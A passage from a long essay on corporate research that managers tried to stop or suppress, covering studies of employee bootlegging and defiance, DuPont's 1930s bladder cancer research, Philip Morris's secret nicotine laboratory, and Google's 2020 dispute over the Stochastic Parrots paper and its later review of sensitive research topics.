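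The new procedures may not have caused the penalty. They applied to everyone at Neptune, so there was no control group of similar employees who kept the old system. Some people may have turned to hidden projects because their official work was already going badly, which would explain both the poor ratings and the extra bootlegging.

Reverse causation is also a problem for the main result. A scientist with a record of success may be able to bootleg because managers trust her, in which case good ratings lead to hidden projects. The three scholars checked for this with a Granger test, which examines whether earlier values of one variable help predict later values of another. Time spent bootlegging in 2007 helped predict ratings in 2010, but ratings in 2008 and 2009 did not help predict bootlegging time in 2010. The scholars conclude that bootlegging drives performance, not the reverse.

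The data don't fully support that conclusion. The employees recalled in 2010 how they had spent their time in 2007, and those who had done well since then may have remembered their side projects more readily. A sample of 238 people could also be too small to detect a modest effect of ratings on bootlegging. The analysis controlled for earlier ratings and support from managers, but some other quality, such as skill at office politics, could still lead to both hidden projects and high ratings. The survey also missed anyone who had been dismissed over a hidden project or had left in frustration.

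Neptune's managers based the rating mainly on a person's practical contribution to the business, including sales and operating costs. Like sales at Hewlett-Packard, the rating is a poor guide to the value of research on a product's harms, so we can conclude less about safety research from the result.

### Carrying on after a refusal

Most of this research concerns people who had not asked for permission. None of the statements on Neptune's bootlegging scale mentions a refusal, and the Ford question about a manager's consent covers both people whose manager said no and people who never asked. Neither number measures how many employees would continue after their manager said no.

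Some researchers have secretly pursued ideas that their managers rejected. In 1982 a Dr Cook at the drug company Beecham suggested using a new membrane filter, designed for dairy products and fruit juice, to extract a compound from fermentation broth. His manager said no, but Cook and his team worked on it secretly for a year with help from the filter's supplier. Beecham eventually invested tens of millions of pounds in a plant that used the technology. At Toshiba, Tetsuya Mizoguchi secretly developed a laptop computer after management had rejected the idea, and the company launched it in 1985. Both men were refused at the proposal stage, whereas House was told to stop work already under way.

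Continuing a project after an explicit order to stop is probably much rarer than bootlegging in general. Criscuolo and her colleagues treat it as an extreme form of bootlegging. Masoudnia's interviewees were all experienced bootleggers, yet some said they would not pursue a rejected idea and others said only that they might. Some had never had an idea rejected outright. Shukla, Bennett and colleagues note in *Disobeying the Leader* that little empirical research exists on employees who defy such orders.

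One study, *In direct breach of managerial edicts*, looked for hidden projects through interviews at a software company and a media agency in south-west England. It describes four things an employee may do after being told to drop an idea: obey and keep proposing others, obey and propose fewer in future, leave the company to pursue the idea elsewhere, or defy the order. These categories come from theory, and the study did not count how often each occurred.

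The study describes defiance as "systemic and rife" in both firms. But its 14 interviewees were four managers and ten employees whose colleagues had named them as exceptionally creative, and the researchers invited the employees to tell stories about disobeying orders. Such a sample can show why people defy their managers but not how many do. One reason for the defiance was the firms' heavy emphasis on costs, which frustrated employees who thought they could test an idea cheaply. Another was that managers suppressed dissenting views and applied the rules inconsistently.

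### How managers respond to disobedience

In *Leaders' responses to creative deviance* (2016), Lin, Mainemelis and Kark examined what happens after an employee defies an order. They studied 226 leader-employee pairs at two advertising firms in China and distinguished five responses by leaders: forgiving, rewarding, punishing, ignoring and manipulating.

Forgiving and punishing affected how much employees disobeyed afterwards, while rewarding, punishing and manipulating affected their later creative performance. Ignoring was not found to affect either. Only punishing affected both, so a manager who punishes someone to restore obedience is likely to affect the quality of their ideas as well. Leaders' responses also depended partly on how much they already supported creativity. Both firms sell creative work, so these results may not carry over to a research laboratory.

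Other surveys have looked at which leaders employees are more likely to defy. *The impact of ethical leadership on employee creative deviance* analyses 316 responses from staff at information and communication technology companies in China's Pearl River Delta. Employees with more ethical leaders were more likely to defy orders to drop an idea, partly because they had more freedom in their jobs. They may have expected a fair hearing if someone found out, so their defiance need not mean that they respected those leaders less. But the survey relied on employees' own answers, and getting away with disobedience might have led some to describe their bosses as more ethical.

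*“Lubricant” or “Stumbling Block”?* reports that defiance in R&D teams was most common under moderately authoritarian leaders and less common under the least and most authoritarian ones. This may be because very relaxed leaders give few orders to defy, while very strict leaders make defiance too dangerous.

Leaders can respond only to disobedience they discover, and scientists are well placed to hide it. Younès (2014), in *Professionals' Resistance or Scientists' Art of Renegotiating the Value of R&D Projects*, studied two cases in which company scientists disagreed with top managers about the value of a project. The scientists could use their expertise to convince managers that the results reflected only the project itself, when they also reflected the scientists' resistance. This worked only while the team stayed united, because a single dissenting colleague could have given the managers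 a second opinion.

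## DuPont and Philip Morris: health research stopped by the company

Most of the hidden projects that management scholars have studied were meant to help the employer. A company scientist who studies harm from the employer's own products or factories may instead produce results that managers don't want. Two well-documented examples are Wilhelm Hueper's research on bladder cancer at the chemical company DuPont in the 1930s and Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele's research on nicotine at the cigarette maker Philip Morris in the early 1980s. Both companies had hired the scientists to do this work, and both later tried to keep them from publishing results.

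### Bladder cancer in DuPont's dye works

In 1895 the German surgeon Ludwig Rehn reported bladder cancer in three of 45 workers who made a synthetic dye. DuPont began hiring dye workers in 1917. *Workers Died of Dyes* (Nabavizadeh, Amend and Breyer, 2021) recounts that Hueper, a German-trained pathologist at the University of Pennsylvania, expected these workers to develop the same disease. He recalled in an interview that he wrote to warn the company's president in 1932 and was told months later that there were no cases. About four months after that, DuPont's medical director, George Gehrmann, came to tell him that there were now 26. Hueper told him to expect more, because the tumours took about fifteen years to appear.

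DuPont disclosed the outbreak at this stage. Gehrmann told a medical symposium in 1933 that examinations of 532 workers had found 25 cases. In July 1934 the company opened the Haskell Laboratory, whose first project was to find the outbreak's cause, according to SNAC's archival record *Haskell Laboratory for Toxicology and Industrial Medicine*. Hueper joined it that year.

Doctors suspected three chemicals, and Hueper concentrated on one, beta-naphthylamine, which later papers call 2-naphthylamine. Other scientists had given chemicals of this family to rabbits and mice without producing bladder tumours. Hueper chose female mongrel dogs because he thought dogs break down these chemicals much as people do. He gave beta-naphthylamine to 16 dogs, by mouth and by injection under the skin, for two to three years, and kept four others for comparison. He tested the animals' blood and urine and inspected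 their bladders with a cystoscope, a thin viewing tube. Thirteen of the 16 developed bladder tumours, the first that anyone had caused in an animal with a chemical.

The experiment was small, but others repeated it. *The Carcinogenic Activity of 2-Naphthylamine* (Bonser, Clayson and colleagues, 1956) credits Hueper and a 1943 study by Bonser with establishing the result in dogs.

### What DuPont did with the result

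Hueper also asked to see the dye plant. He found dyestuffs spread around it and reported this to executives, who then restricted his access. He could use dogs to show that the chemical caused cancer, but he had to visit the plant to learn how much of it the workers were touching and breathing in. Nabavizadeh and colleagues write that DuPont also obstructed his attempts to publish the dog experiments and dismissed him in late 1937.

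The account gives no reason from DuPont for the dismissal. It relies on Hueper's own recollections and on an article by David Michaels about corporate decisions, so the company's side is largely missing. The restrictions followed Hueper's complaint about the plant, so it is plausible that managers were reacting to unwelcome information, but a quarrel over something else could also have contributed.

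There is no report that Hueper or his colleagues secretly continued the research inside DuPont. That would have been difficult, because a new experiment required dosing and housing dogs in the company's laboratory for years, and Hueper could not get back into the plant. But the main experiment was already complete, so he most needed a journal to publish it. Hueper published the full report in 1938 with F. H. Wiley and H. D. Wolfe, so the finding had probably stayed unpublished for no more than a year or two. It is unclear how he overcame DuPont's obstruction, or whether the company eventually consented.

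He continued working on the wider subject of occupational cancer elsewhere. After moving to a drug company in New York, he wrote a textbook on it, published in 1942. In *Discovering Environmental Cancer* (1997), the historian Christopher Sellers identifies this as the first textbook on occupational cancer. From 1948 until he retired in 1964, he ran the environmental cancer section of the US National Cancer Institute.

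DuPont acted on some of his findings. The dye works introduced new hygiene rules and moved most work with beta-naphthylamine into one building, according to SNAC. But DuPont kept making and using the chemical until 1955, 17 years after the paper appeared. In 1976 the company said that 339 of about 2,000 workers exposed between 1919 and 1955 had developed bladder cancer. The true number was higher, since nobody had followed the workers who left during those years.

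Publication alone did not end the exposure. Several surveys of workers, most from the early 1950s, added evidence that was harder to dismiss than tumours in dogs. In some groups of men, as many as one in five could expect a bladder tumour. Badger writes in *Miscellaneous Chemical Carcinogens* that many of the major chemical companies stopped making 2-naphthylamine as a result.

DuPont chose not to test a related chemical, ortho-toluidine, even though it had a toxicology laboratory, according to Harvard Public Health's discussion of research by the journalist Jim Morris. Others had already reported tumours in animals. The Center for Public Integrity's *High bladder cancer rate shrouds New York plant* reports that by 1955 DuPont knew of such results and was protecting its own workers, but that it did not warn customers such as the tyre maker Goodyear until 1977. A decision not to start a study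 is much less likely to come to light than a decision to stop one, because there is no paper to block and no scientist to dismiss.

### Rats that pressed a lever for nicotine

Philip Morris hired DeNoble in April 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine. Company chemists were making slightly altered versions of the molecule, called analogues, hoping one would keep nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, given for the US government in its lawsuit against tobacco companies, DeNoble said he took the job because he thought he could make cigarettes safer. He recruited Mele, another specialist in how drugs affect behaviour.

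The laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, was secret from the beginning. Staff brought the animals in at night or very early in the morning, and for about two years managers did not let the scientists discuss the details with other researchers at the company. The company nevertheless had a commercial purpose for the work. In a 1979 plan that Waxman (1995) read to Congress in *Tobacco and America's Youth*, Philip Morris staff justified the behavioural research as a way to develop "new and improved smoking products".

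To compare the analogues with nicotine, DeNoble needed a reliable measure of how rewarding nicotine was. He used self-administration, which Henningfield's *Written Direct* describes as an animal giving itself a dose of a drug. Each rat had a tube into a vein and two levers, one that did nothing and one that switched on a pump that delivered the drug. If a rat pressed the second lever more and more often and kept doing so, the drug was a reinforcer, meaning the animal would work to get it.

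At least three teams had already published studies of rats taking nicotine this way, but they had used food to encourage the rats. That made it hard to tell whether the rats wanted nicotine or had learned to associate the lever with food. DeNoble and Mele delivered each dose in three to four seconds instead of 11 to 13, which let them do without the food. They used about 18 rats, though not every rat went through every stage. The rats pressed the lever for nicotine, and they pressed more often when the scientists reduced the dose per press.

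The scientists then gave some rats mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and those rats did not take nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's effects elsewhere in the body, kept pressing. These results indicated that the rats wanted nicotine for its effect on their brains.

DeNoble called nicotine a weak reinforcer because rats worked less hard for it than for cocaine, although alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats. He did not claim that the rats' self-administration of nicotine proved it addictive. Self-administration is one sign that people may abuse a drug, but scientists need other evidence before they call it addictive.

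### Which results the company would publish

The laboratory did several other experiments, and the company treated the results differently. The table follows DeNoble's testimony.

| What the scientists found | What Philip Morris did |
|---|---|
| Injected nicotine makes rats collapse | Allowed a general paper in 1981, then refused one on the brain areas responsible |
| Rats press a lever for nicotine | Approved a paper in January 1983, then ordered its withdrawal that summer |
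| Rats become tolerant, so the same dose affects them less over time | Refused permission to publish |
| Rats' behaviour does not change when regular nicotine stops | Encouraged publication |
| Nicotine and acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, are more rewarding together | Supported the research and kept it confidential |

This comes close to the double standard test that Martin and Delborne recommend, because the same small team produced all the results for the same managers. DeNoble said the experiment on stopping nicotine was the only one managers encouraged him to publish. His boss, Jim Charles, described it in a March 1983 memo as "most important for PM and the industry". The experiment found no withdrawal symptoms, which were then considered a classic sign of drug dependence, so it helped a company that wanted evidence that nicotine was not addictive. Managers blocked the lever-pressing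 paper even though *Psychopharmacology* had accepted it after peer review, so weak methods do not explain their decision.

Managers could also welcome a result and keep it secret, as they did with the acetaldehyde research. They code-named the chemical E-44. At a meeting in January 1982, executives discussed whether the most rewarding mixture could go into a product to be sold first in South America, and headquarters later asked for the best ratio. DeNoble doesn't know whether Philip Morris ever used the answer, and the company has said that it did not use its secret nicotine research to create products. The secrecy here looks like normal protection of a possible product. As DeNoble later argued, that reason did not apply to the paper on lever pressing, because it revealed no product plans.

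### From a withdrawn paper to an empty laboratory

The journal was due to publish the paper in September 1983. DeNoble testified that Charles and the research director, Tom Osdene, told him in July to withdraw it. He did not remember the exact reason, but thought Charles had said the work was sensitive, the timing was wrong, and the company would try to publish it later. Managers also stopped him from presenting the results at a psychology conference.

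Families of dead smokers were then suing tobacco companies, and a central issue was whether smokers could choose to stop. Company lawyers spent about six months in the laboratory reviewing and copying documents, and Charles and Osdene told the scientists the reason was the threat of litigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lab* (1994) puts the order to withdraw in August, the month Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, sued Philip Morris and two other companies. If DeNoble's date is right, the order came shortly before she sued, but other claims were already under way.

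Sources also disagree about when DeNoble briefed executives in New York. One of them, Ross Millhiser, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". DeNoble generally dated the meeting to 1982, which would mean the company approved his paper after senior people had heard the results. The newspaper's date of June 1983 would put the order to withdraw the paper only weeks after the briefing. DeNoble's date suggests that the lawsuits changed the company's mind, but if the newspaper's date is right, executives could instead have been reacting to the findings themselves.

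Philip Morris let the experiments continue after the withdrawal and promoted DeNoble on 1 August 1983. In September managers discussed moving the research to Switzerland or a university, or having the two scientists leave and continue it as contractors. DeNoble said the managers were worried that outsiders would misinterpret the acetaldehyde work if it leaked. They adopted none of these options, and in January 1984 they told him to expand the laboratory.

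On the afternoon of 5 April 1984, Charles called DeNoble in, praised his work and told him that Philip Morris was ending animal research immediately. Charles told him to turn off the equipment, stop all experiments and kill the rats, and DeNoble did so. The company cancelled the scientists' passes, so they could not get back in the next day.

DeNoble testified that he was told the research was stopped because it was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. Ten years after the closure, the Los Angeles Times reported that Charles had called it strictly a business decision. The two explanations are compatible, because evidence that helped plaintiffs could cost the company a lot of money.

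Nothing suggests that the experiments continued secretly after that day, and it is hard to see how they could have. DeNoble had lost his animals, his instruments and his access to the building, whereas House had a sympathetic manager and a working display. About a week later the company called DeNoble back because nobody else could open the safe that held the controlled drugs. He found cut wires hanging from the ceiling and some tables, but the cages and the data were gone.

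Philip Morris had not destroyed every record, so it still had much of the information after its scientists could no longer add to it. Formal reports went to its central files, and some later became trial exhibits. Its lawyers had also made copies. Outside lawyers analysed the two men's studies in a draft report for the company's own lawyers, according to SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*.

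DeNoble and Mele stayed on the payroll, with offices across the river from the laboratory, while they looked for other work. DeNoble could also have taken a cash settlement, or a lesser job that Charles compared to being a janitor. Keeping them on made the closure less harsh, but neither had a laboratory where he could continue the research.

### Ten years to reach Congress

After leaving the company, the scientists were still not free to publish, because each had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined. DeNoble's had no end date. In March 1985, when he was working at a drug company, he asked Philip Morris for permission to submit the research to a journal. Osdene refused in May.

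The following year, without permission, the two men sent *Psychopharmacology* the paper on lever pressing and another on the brain areas that nicotine affects, and presented the tolerance results at a conference in St. Louis. DeNoble accepted that companies hold back research to protect a product or a patent, but he thought Philip Morris was withholding this work only because it disliked the results. After the conference, a company lawyer, Eric Taussig, wrote to remind the two men of their agreement.

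When nothing else happened, they spoke again in August at a psychology conference in Washington, where the company sent a former colleague, Frank Ryan, to photograph them. In a second letter, Taussig threatened action over any further breach. DeNoble phoned him to say that two papers were already on the way to publication. It was too late to stop the one on brain areas, but the scientists withdrew the lever-pressing paper for a second time because they could not afford a long court fight. No journal had published it by the time DeNoble testified in the government's case, which went to trial in 2004.

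The work continued elsewhere only in a limited sense. The two scientists released some old results but did no new nicotine experiments in the years that DeNoble described. The tolerance and brain findings reached other scientists about two years after the laboratory closed. The lever-pressing results became public about eleven years after the 1983 withdrawal.

DeNoble's research became public partly by luck. He had sent a draft to Jack Henningfield, a friend from his postdoctoral training who later worked at the National Institute on Drug Abuse. In March 1994 David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, mentioned a rumour about a tobacco company's experiments with rats. Henningfield recognised the story and told Kessler what had happened. FDA investigators had already contacted DeNoble, who told them he was bound by a secrecy agreement.

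Henry Waxman, chairman of a House subcommittee on health, then disclosed the study and publicly asked Philip Morris to release the two scientists from the confidentiality agreements that had kept them quiet for years. The company did so, and the scientists testified on 28 April 1994. Tobacco executives had recently sworn to the same subcommittee that their products were not addictive, as TIME's *Is That Smoke, Or Do I Smell a Rat?* describes.

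Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive and that it had suppressed the results, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. The company said that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that some of it had been published, but would not comment on the withdrawn paper, according to the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. Steven Parrish, a senior vice president, argued that DeNoble had made his findings more dramatic over time. Parrish told the hearing that the company did the nicotine research because it wanted to know more about its products, which he said made sense, the Roanoke Times reported.

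The company had a point about addiction. DeNoble told the committee that "you cannot prove addiction from a rat", according to another Los Angeles Times (1994) report, though he considered his results a strong indicator. Philip Morris's denial of suppression is much less convincing, because it approved a paper, ordered its withdrawal after a journal had accepted it, and later threatened the scientists when they tried again. Herbert Barry, the journal's editor, also remembered that the company didn't want its own scientists publishing evidence that nicotine was addictive or harmful. Waxman acknowledged that the company owned the research and probably had no legal duty to publish it, but a company can suppress a finding lawfully.

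### When better evidence makes a veto more likely

In November 1983 DeNoble arranged for Shep Pollack, whom he believed to be the president of Philip Morris USA, to watch a rat press for nicotine. Pollack asked whether this meant that nicotine was addictive. Fred Newman, a company lawyer, told DeNoble not to answer. Newman then asked whether a government agency would use the same test, and DeNoble said the National Institute on Drug Abuse would use exactly that test. By DeNoble's account, Newman complained that the scientists had turned Philip Morris into a pharmaceutical company, then practically pulled Pollack out of the room.

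Improving the research also gave Philip Morris a stronger reason to stop it, because a more rigorous experiment, such as one that met an official standard, would more easily persuade a jury or regulator who saw it. The company's managers did not doubt that nicotine affected the brain, and DeNoble said he never heard anyone there seriously challenge the idea that people smoked mainly for that reason. Packard's managers, by contrast, had doubted that anyone would buy House's display, and sales resolved that doubt.

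Philip Morris eventually closed the laboratory, but two months after Pollack's visit it told DeNoble to expand it, so good evidence of harm did not automatically lead the company to stop the research. The company could use knowledge about nicotine to design cigarettes, and it seems to have tolerated the risk until the litigation became more threatening.

Managers can find a safety invention as threatening as a study showing harm, because a successful invention may imply that the existing product is dangerous. Scientists and consultants for the tobacco company Liggett spent more than 20 years developing a catalyst that was supposed to destroy cancer-causing compounds in smoke. James Mold, its former assistant research director, testified that Liggett dropped the project in about 1979 because a safer cigarette would incriminate the company for having sold the others. He said the company also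 forbade him to publish the research. The closure of DeNoble's laboratory also ended his work on 2'-methylnicotine, a promising nicotine analogue with less effect on the heart.

Evidence of harm can also benefit a company that acts on it. In 1947, DuPont's medical director wrote to another manufacturer, Calco, to warn it about beta-naphthylamine. When workers with cancer later sued, DuPont's lawyers produced the letter to show that the company had warned its customer, and the suits ended, according to rustybolt.info's repost of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2021), a book by Michaels. The repost is a weak source for the details of the litigation, but it is plausible that sharing a finding can protect a company in court and that a withheld finding may be used against it.

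Companies sometimes publish such findings themselves. *Lifetime carcinogenicity study of 1- and 2-naphthylamine in dogs* (Purchase, Kalinowski and colleagues, 1981), from a laboratory of the British chemical company ICI, reported that every dog given pure 2-naphthylamine developed bladder cancer within 34 months. By then scientists had known about the danger for decades and many manufacturers had abandoned the chemical, so a company had little to lose by confirming it. The same study found no sign that 1-naphthylamine caused cancer, which would have been welcome news to any company still using it.

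## Google: a paper on language models and a chatbot held back

In 2020 Google tried to stop a paper on language models that had some authors outside the company and was already under review at a conference. The work needed no laboratory, so Google could not end it by closing one, as Philip Morris had done with DeNoble's nicotine research. Managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She was out of the company about two weeks later, and the paper appeared the following March. Over the same period, Google executives refused to release a chatbot that some of the company's researchers wanted to launch, partly because the executives doubted it was safe.

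### What the paper argued

A language model learns to predict words from the text around them. By 2020 Google was using one called BERT to interpret search queries, and OpenAI had released a much larger one, GPT-3. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) recounts that Gebru and her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, learned in September 2020 that 40 colleagues had met to discuss the technology's future without inviting anyone from their team. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they put together a group of seven authors, five of them at Google, for a paper on language models.

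In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues reviewed existing research and asked whether language models were becoming too big. One concern was carbon emissions. They cited an estimate that a single training procedure, which automatically tried out many model designs, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They argued that people in the Maldives would suffer early from climate change, but nobody was building similar models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

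"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that developers were collecting more text than anyone could check. Text from the internet overrepresents young people and people in rich countries, and a model trained on it can pick up racist or sexist associations. The paper recommended collecting only as much data as a developer could afford to document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raised two other concerns, both about what the models do with language. Researchers were working to raise test scores, which did not show that a model understood anything, and readers tend to assume that fluent text has a meaning behind it. The paper called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together according to probability, without reference to what they mean. It gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated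 his "good morning" as "attack them".

Mitchell expected the paper to bore readers, and an academic who read the submitted version called it "middle of the road", according to Simonite. But it mentioned BERT more than a dozen times, and BERT was by then part of Google's most profitable product.

### The order to withdraw it

Gebru told Google's press and policy staff about the paper before she started writing it. In October she told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, who replied that he would learn from reading it. Bender (2022) says in the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* that the paper passed Google's internal approval before the authors submitted it to a conference on fairness and technology, which had a deadline of 7 October. They also sent it to more than 30 people for comment.

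In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president, called Gebru to a meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her that product leaders and others had found the paper unacceptable, and gave her until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, to withdraw it or take off the names. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, received a list of objections that he was allowed to read aloud to her but not to send. By Gebru's account, the list included no requests for specific changes. The objections were that the paper was too casual and too bleak, along with the claim that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.

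Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. Kacholia asked her to confirm that it would be withdrawn or its links to Google removed. On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and agreed to a more transparent process in future. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had prepared her team. She also emailed an internal list for women at Google Brain, the research group she belonged to, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference.

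Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately. She said parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

Google says that Gebru resigned and she says that she was fired, but their accounts of what happened largely agree. Gebru told Bloomberg that she had offered to resign after a transition period if the company would not address her concerns, according to Fortune (2020). Dean wrote to staff that she had threatened to leave and "work on an end date", in an email published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She did not offer to leave that day in either account. Google chose the date and gave her conduct as a reason, so "fired" is more accurate than "resigned". The dispute began with the order about the paper, but Google might have kept her if she had not sent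 the second email.

### Google's objections

Dean said he rejected the paper because the researchers had shared it only a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and because it ignored relevant research. He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but not newer work showing much greater efficiency, and discussed bias but not recent attempts to reduce it.

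Google's complaint about the deadline is weak. Dean acknowledges in his email that someone at Google approved the paper for submission. Vice reported that the authors submitted it for internal review on 7 October and got approval a day later, which does not quite fit Bender's recollection that approval came before submission. Vice also reported figures collected by staff showing that 41 per cent of approvals came after the deadline. If those figures are right, Google often let researchers do what it criticised Gebru for.

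The complaint about missing research has more substance. Dean and other Google researchers later calculated that the emissions estimate the paper relied on was about 88 times too high for a company with data centres as efficient as Google's. But an author can fix such an omission by adding a few paragraphs, and the published version discusses smaller versions of BERT and efforts to make hardware and software more efficient. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft already cited 128 works and mentioned several attempts to cut computing costs and measure bias. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review.

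The conference's anonymous reviewers had finished their main assessments before the dispute became public, and the organisers accepted the paper on 22 December. Like the journal's acceptance of DeNoble's article, this makes poor quality a less convincing explanation for the veto.

Simonite could not find out who decided to block the paper or why. One employee said that resistance to research grew the closer it got to search and advertising. If that was why the paper was blocked, this was suppression. Others suspected that rival teams working on responsible AI thought Gebru was encroaching on their territory. She had also fought with managers for years over how Google treated women and Black employees. Google said that managers were guarded about the feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company. That could explain why Bengio had to read the feedback aloud, but not why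 it included no changes she could make.

Gebru's earlier experience at Microsoft had been very different. While working there in 2018, she and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published evidence that face-analysis services from Microsoft and IBM were nearly perfect at identifying the gender of white men but very inaccurate for Black women. A Microsoft product manager questioned her about the study, but she faced no further challenge, and the research lab featured a New York Times article about it on its homepage. Microsoft kept its researchers relatively separate from the rest of the business, whereas at Google product leaders helped decide what happened to the paper on language models.

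### Publication without Google's name

Mitchell tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would support Google's claim that it could regulate itself. After Gebru left, Mitchell began documenting what had happened and ran a script to find notes in her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and had taken confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Her dismissal is therefore connected to the veto, but Google's stated reason was that she had collected documents, not that she had done further research on language models.

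The final text was due on 22 January, two days after her suspension. Google still did not let its staff appear as authors with their company affiliation. Gebru, who no longer worked there, gave her affiliation as Black in AI, a group she had co-founded. Another author is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". This was apparently a joke about the unnamed reviewers, since Gebru had titled her reply to them "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". The other three Google authors are not listed.

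This was a small and very visible way of continuing the work unofficially. The altered name satisfied the wording of an order but not its purpose, much like House's display, which was out of the lab when Packard returned. The three colleagues whose names disappeared seem to have complied, although the paper still included their work.

Google could order its name removed from the paper but had little power to prevent publication, because it did not employ Bender, who had tenure, or her graduate student. The paper also relied on published research and required none of Google's chips or private data. Philip Morris had more power over DeNoble and Mele because it could hold them to their confidentiality agreements.

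The attempt to stop the paper brought it far more readers. Someone leaked the Google-approved version on Reddit. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. The conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a researcher in Canada, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company.

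### What could continue elsewhere

In December 2021 Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute so that researchers could study AI's harms without working for a large technology company. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bender continued to write about language models at her university, and in 2022 she and Chirag Shah published a paper on their use in search, the Google product closest to the original dispute.

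Once outside Google, Gebru and Mitchell could still criticise its products but could no longer help change them before launch. Members of their team had persuaded engineers to stop Gmail's suggested replies from referring to engineers as men by default. They had also helped convince the company to offer only a restricted face-recognition service, even though this meant giving up potential sales.

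The paper's main recommendation, to consider directions other than ever larger models, had little effect on the companies. In slides from September 2022, Bender said that the development of large language models had not slowed down. She listed a Google model with 540 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion.

### The review of "sensitive topics"

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) reported that the company had tightened its control over research papers that year. Google already checked papers for trade secrets. Under the new procedure, which three employees said began in June, researchers also had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain topics.

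The topics included face analysis, sentiment analysis (using software to judge the emotion in a text) and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Studies of bias in Google's services also needed the extra review. So did research on China, Iran and Israel; religion; COVID-19; the oil, insurance and telecoms industries; and technologies such as self-driving cars, home security, location data and recommendation systems. According to an internal page, projects that seemed harmless increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal problems.

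Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. It described changes to these papers:

| Subject | In the draft or before the request | In the published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation; a mention of YouTube | Such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity; no Google products |
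| Understanding a foreign language | A clearer reference to mistakes by Google Translate | The authors used Google Translate and fixed inaccurate translations |
| Personal data that language models reveal | Possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law | The finding, without the legal risks |

The first change is the most serious because it turned a list of harms into a list of benefits. A senior manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said in the same message that this did not mean hiding from real challenges. The published paper did not credit Google's researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

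The third change is easier to defend. The researchers had shown that a language model could reproduce private information and a page from a Harry Potter novel. They were not necessarily qualified to say whether this was illegal, and a company would not want its staff's legal opinion to appear in a lawsuit. Readers still got the main result, and Bender and colleagues cite research of this kind in their paper. But the process took more than 100 emails. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained to colleagues about lawyers' changes to what was probably the same paper. He said the lawyers had played down the problems and removed references to Google's technology, and he compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

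In all three cases the authors accepted changes and published. This kind of control is harder to notice than an order to withdraw a paper, because readers of the final version cannot tell that its emphasis changed. Google declined to comment on the Reuters report, but Dean said that month that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That is good evidence that Google did not ban the subject, but little evidence of how the papers changed during review.

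Google was also cautious before it introduced the procedure. It discussed its first paper on fairness in machine learning internally for months, and lawyers met with Mitchell several times about a study that aimed to detect smiles equally well across races and genders. It is unclear whether the paper by Gebru and Bender went through the "sensitive topics" review. Dean described the paper's assessment as part of the regular process.

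Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to review Gebru's exit, according to The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*. When the review ended in early 2021, Dean apologised for not handling the matter more sensitively. Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, and made progress on diversity part of senior managers' performance reviews. It also promised researchers firmer guidance on its priorities. A Google source told Simonite that this meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial projects. Gebru had asked who was judging her work, and she suspected people in those groups of blocking it. Bengio left for Apple.

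### Publication at Google DeepMind

In 2023 Google merged its Brain group with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. In 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth releasing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo. In 2017 Google researchers had published the design of the transformer, on which nearly all large language models rely. One current researcher said of the new rules, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

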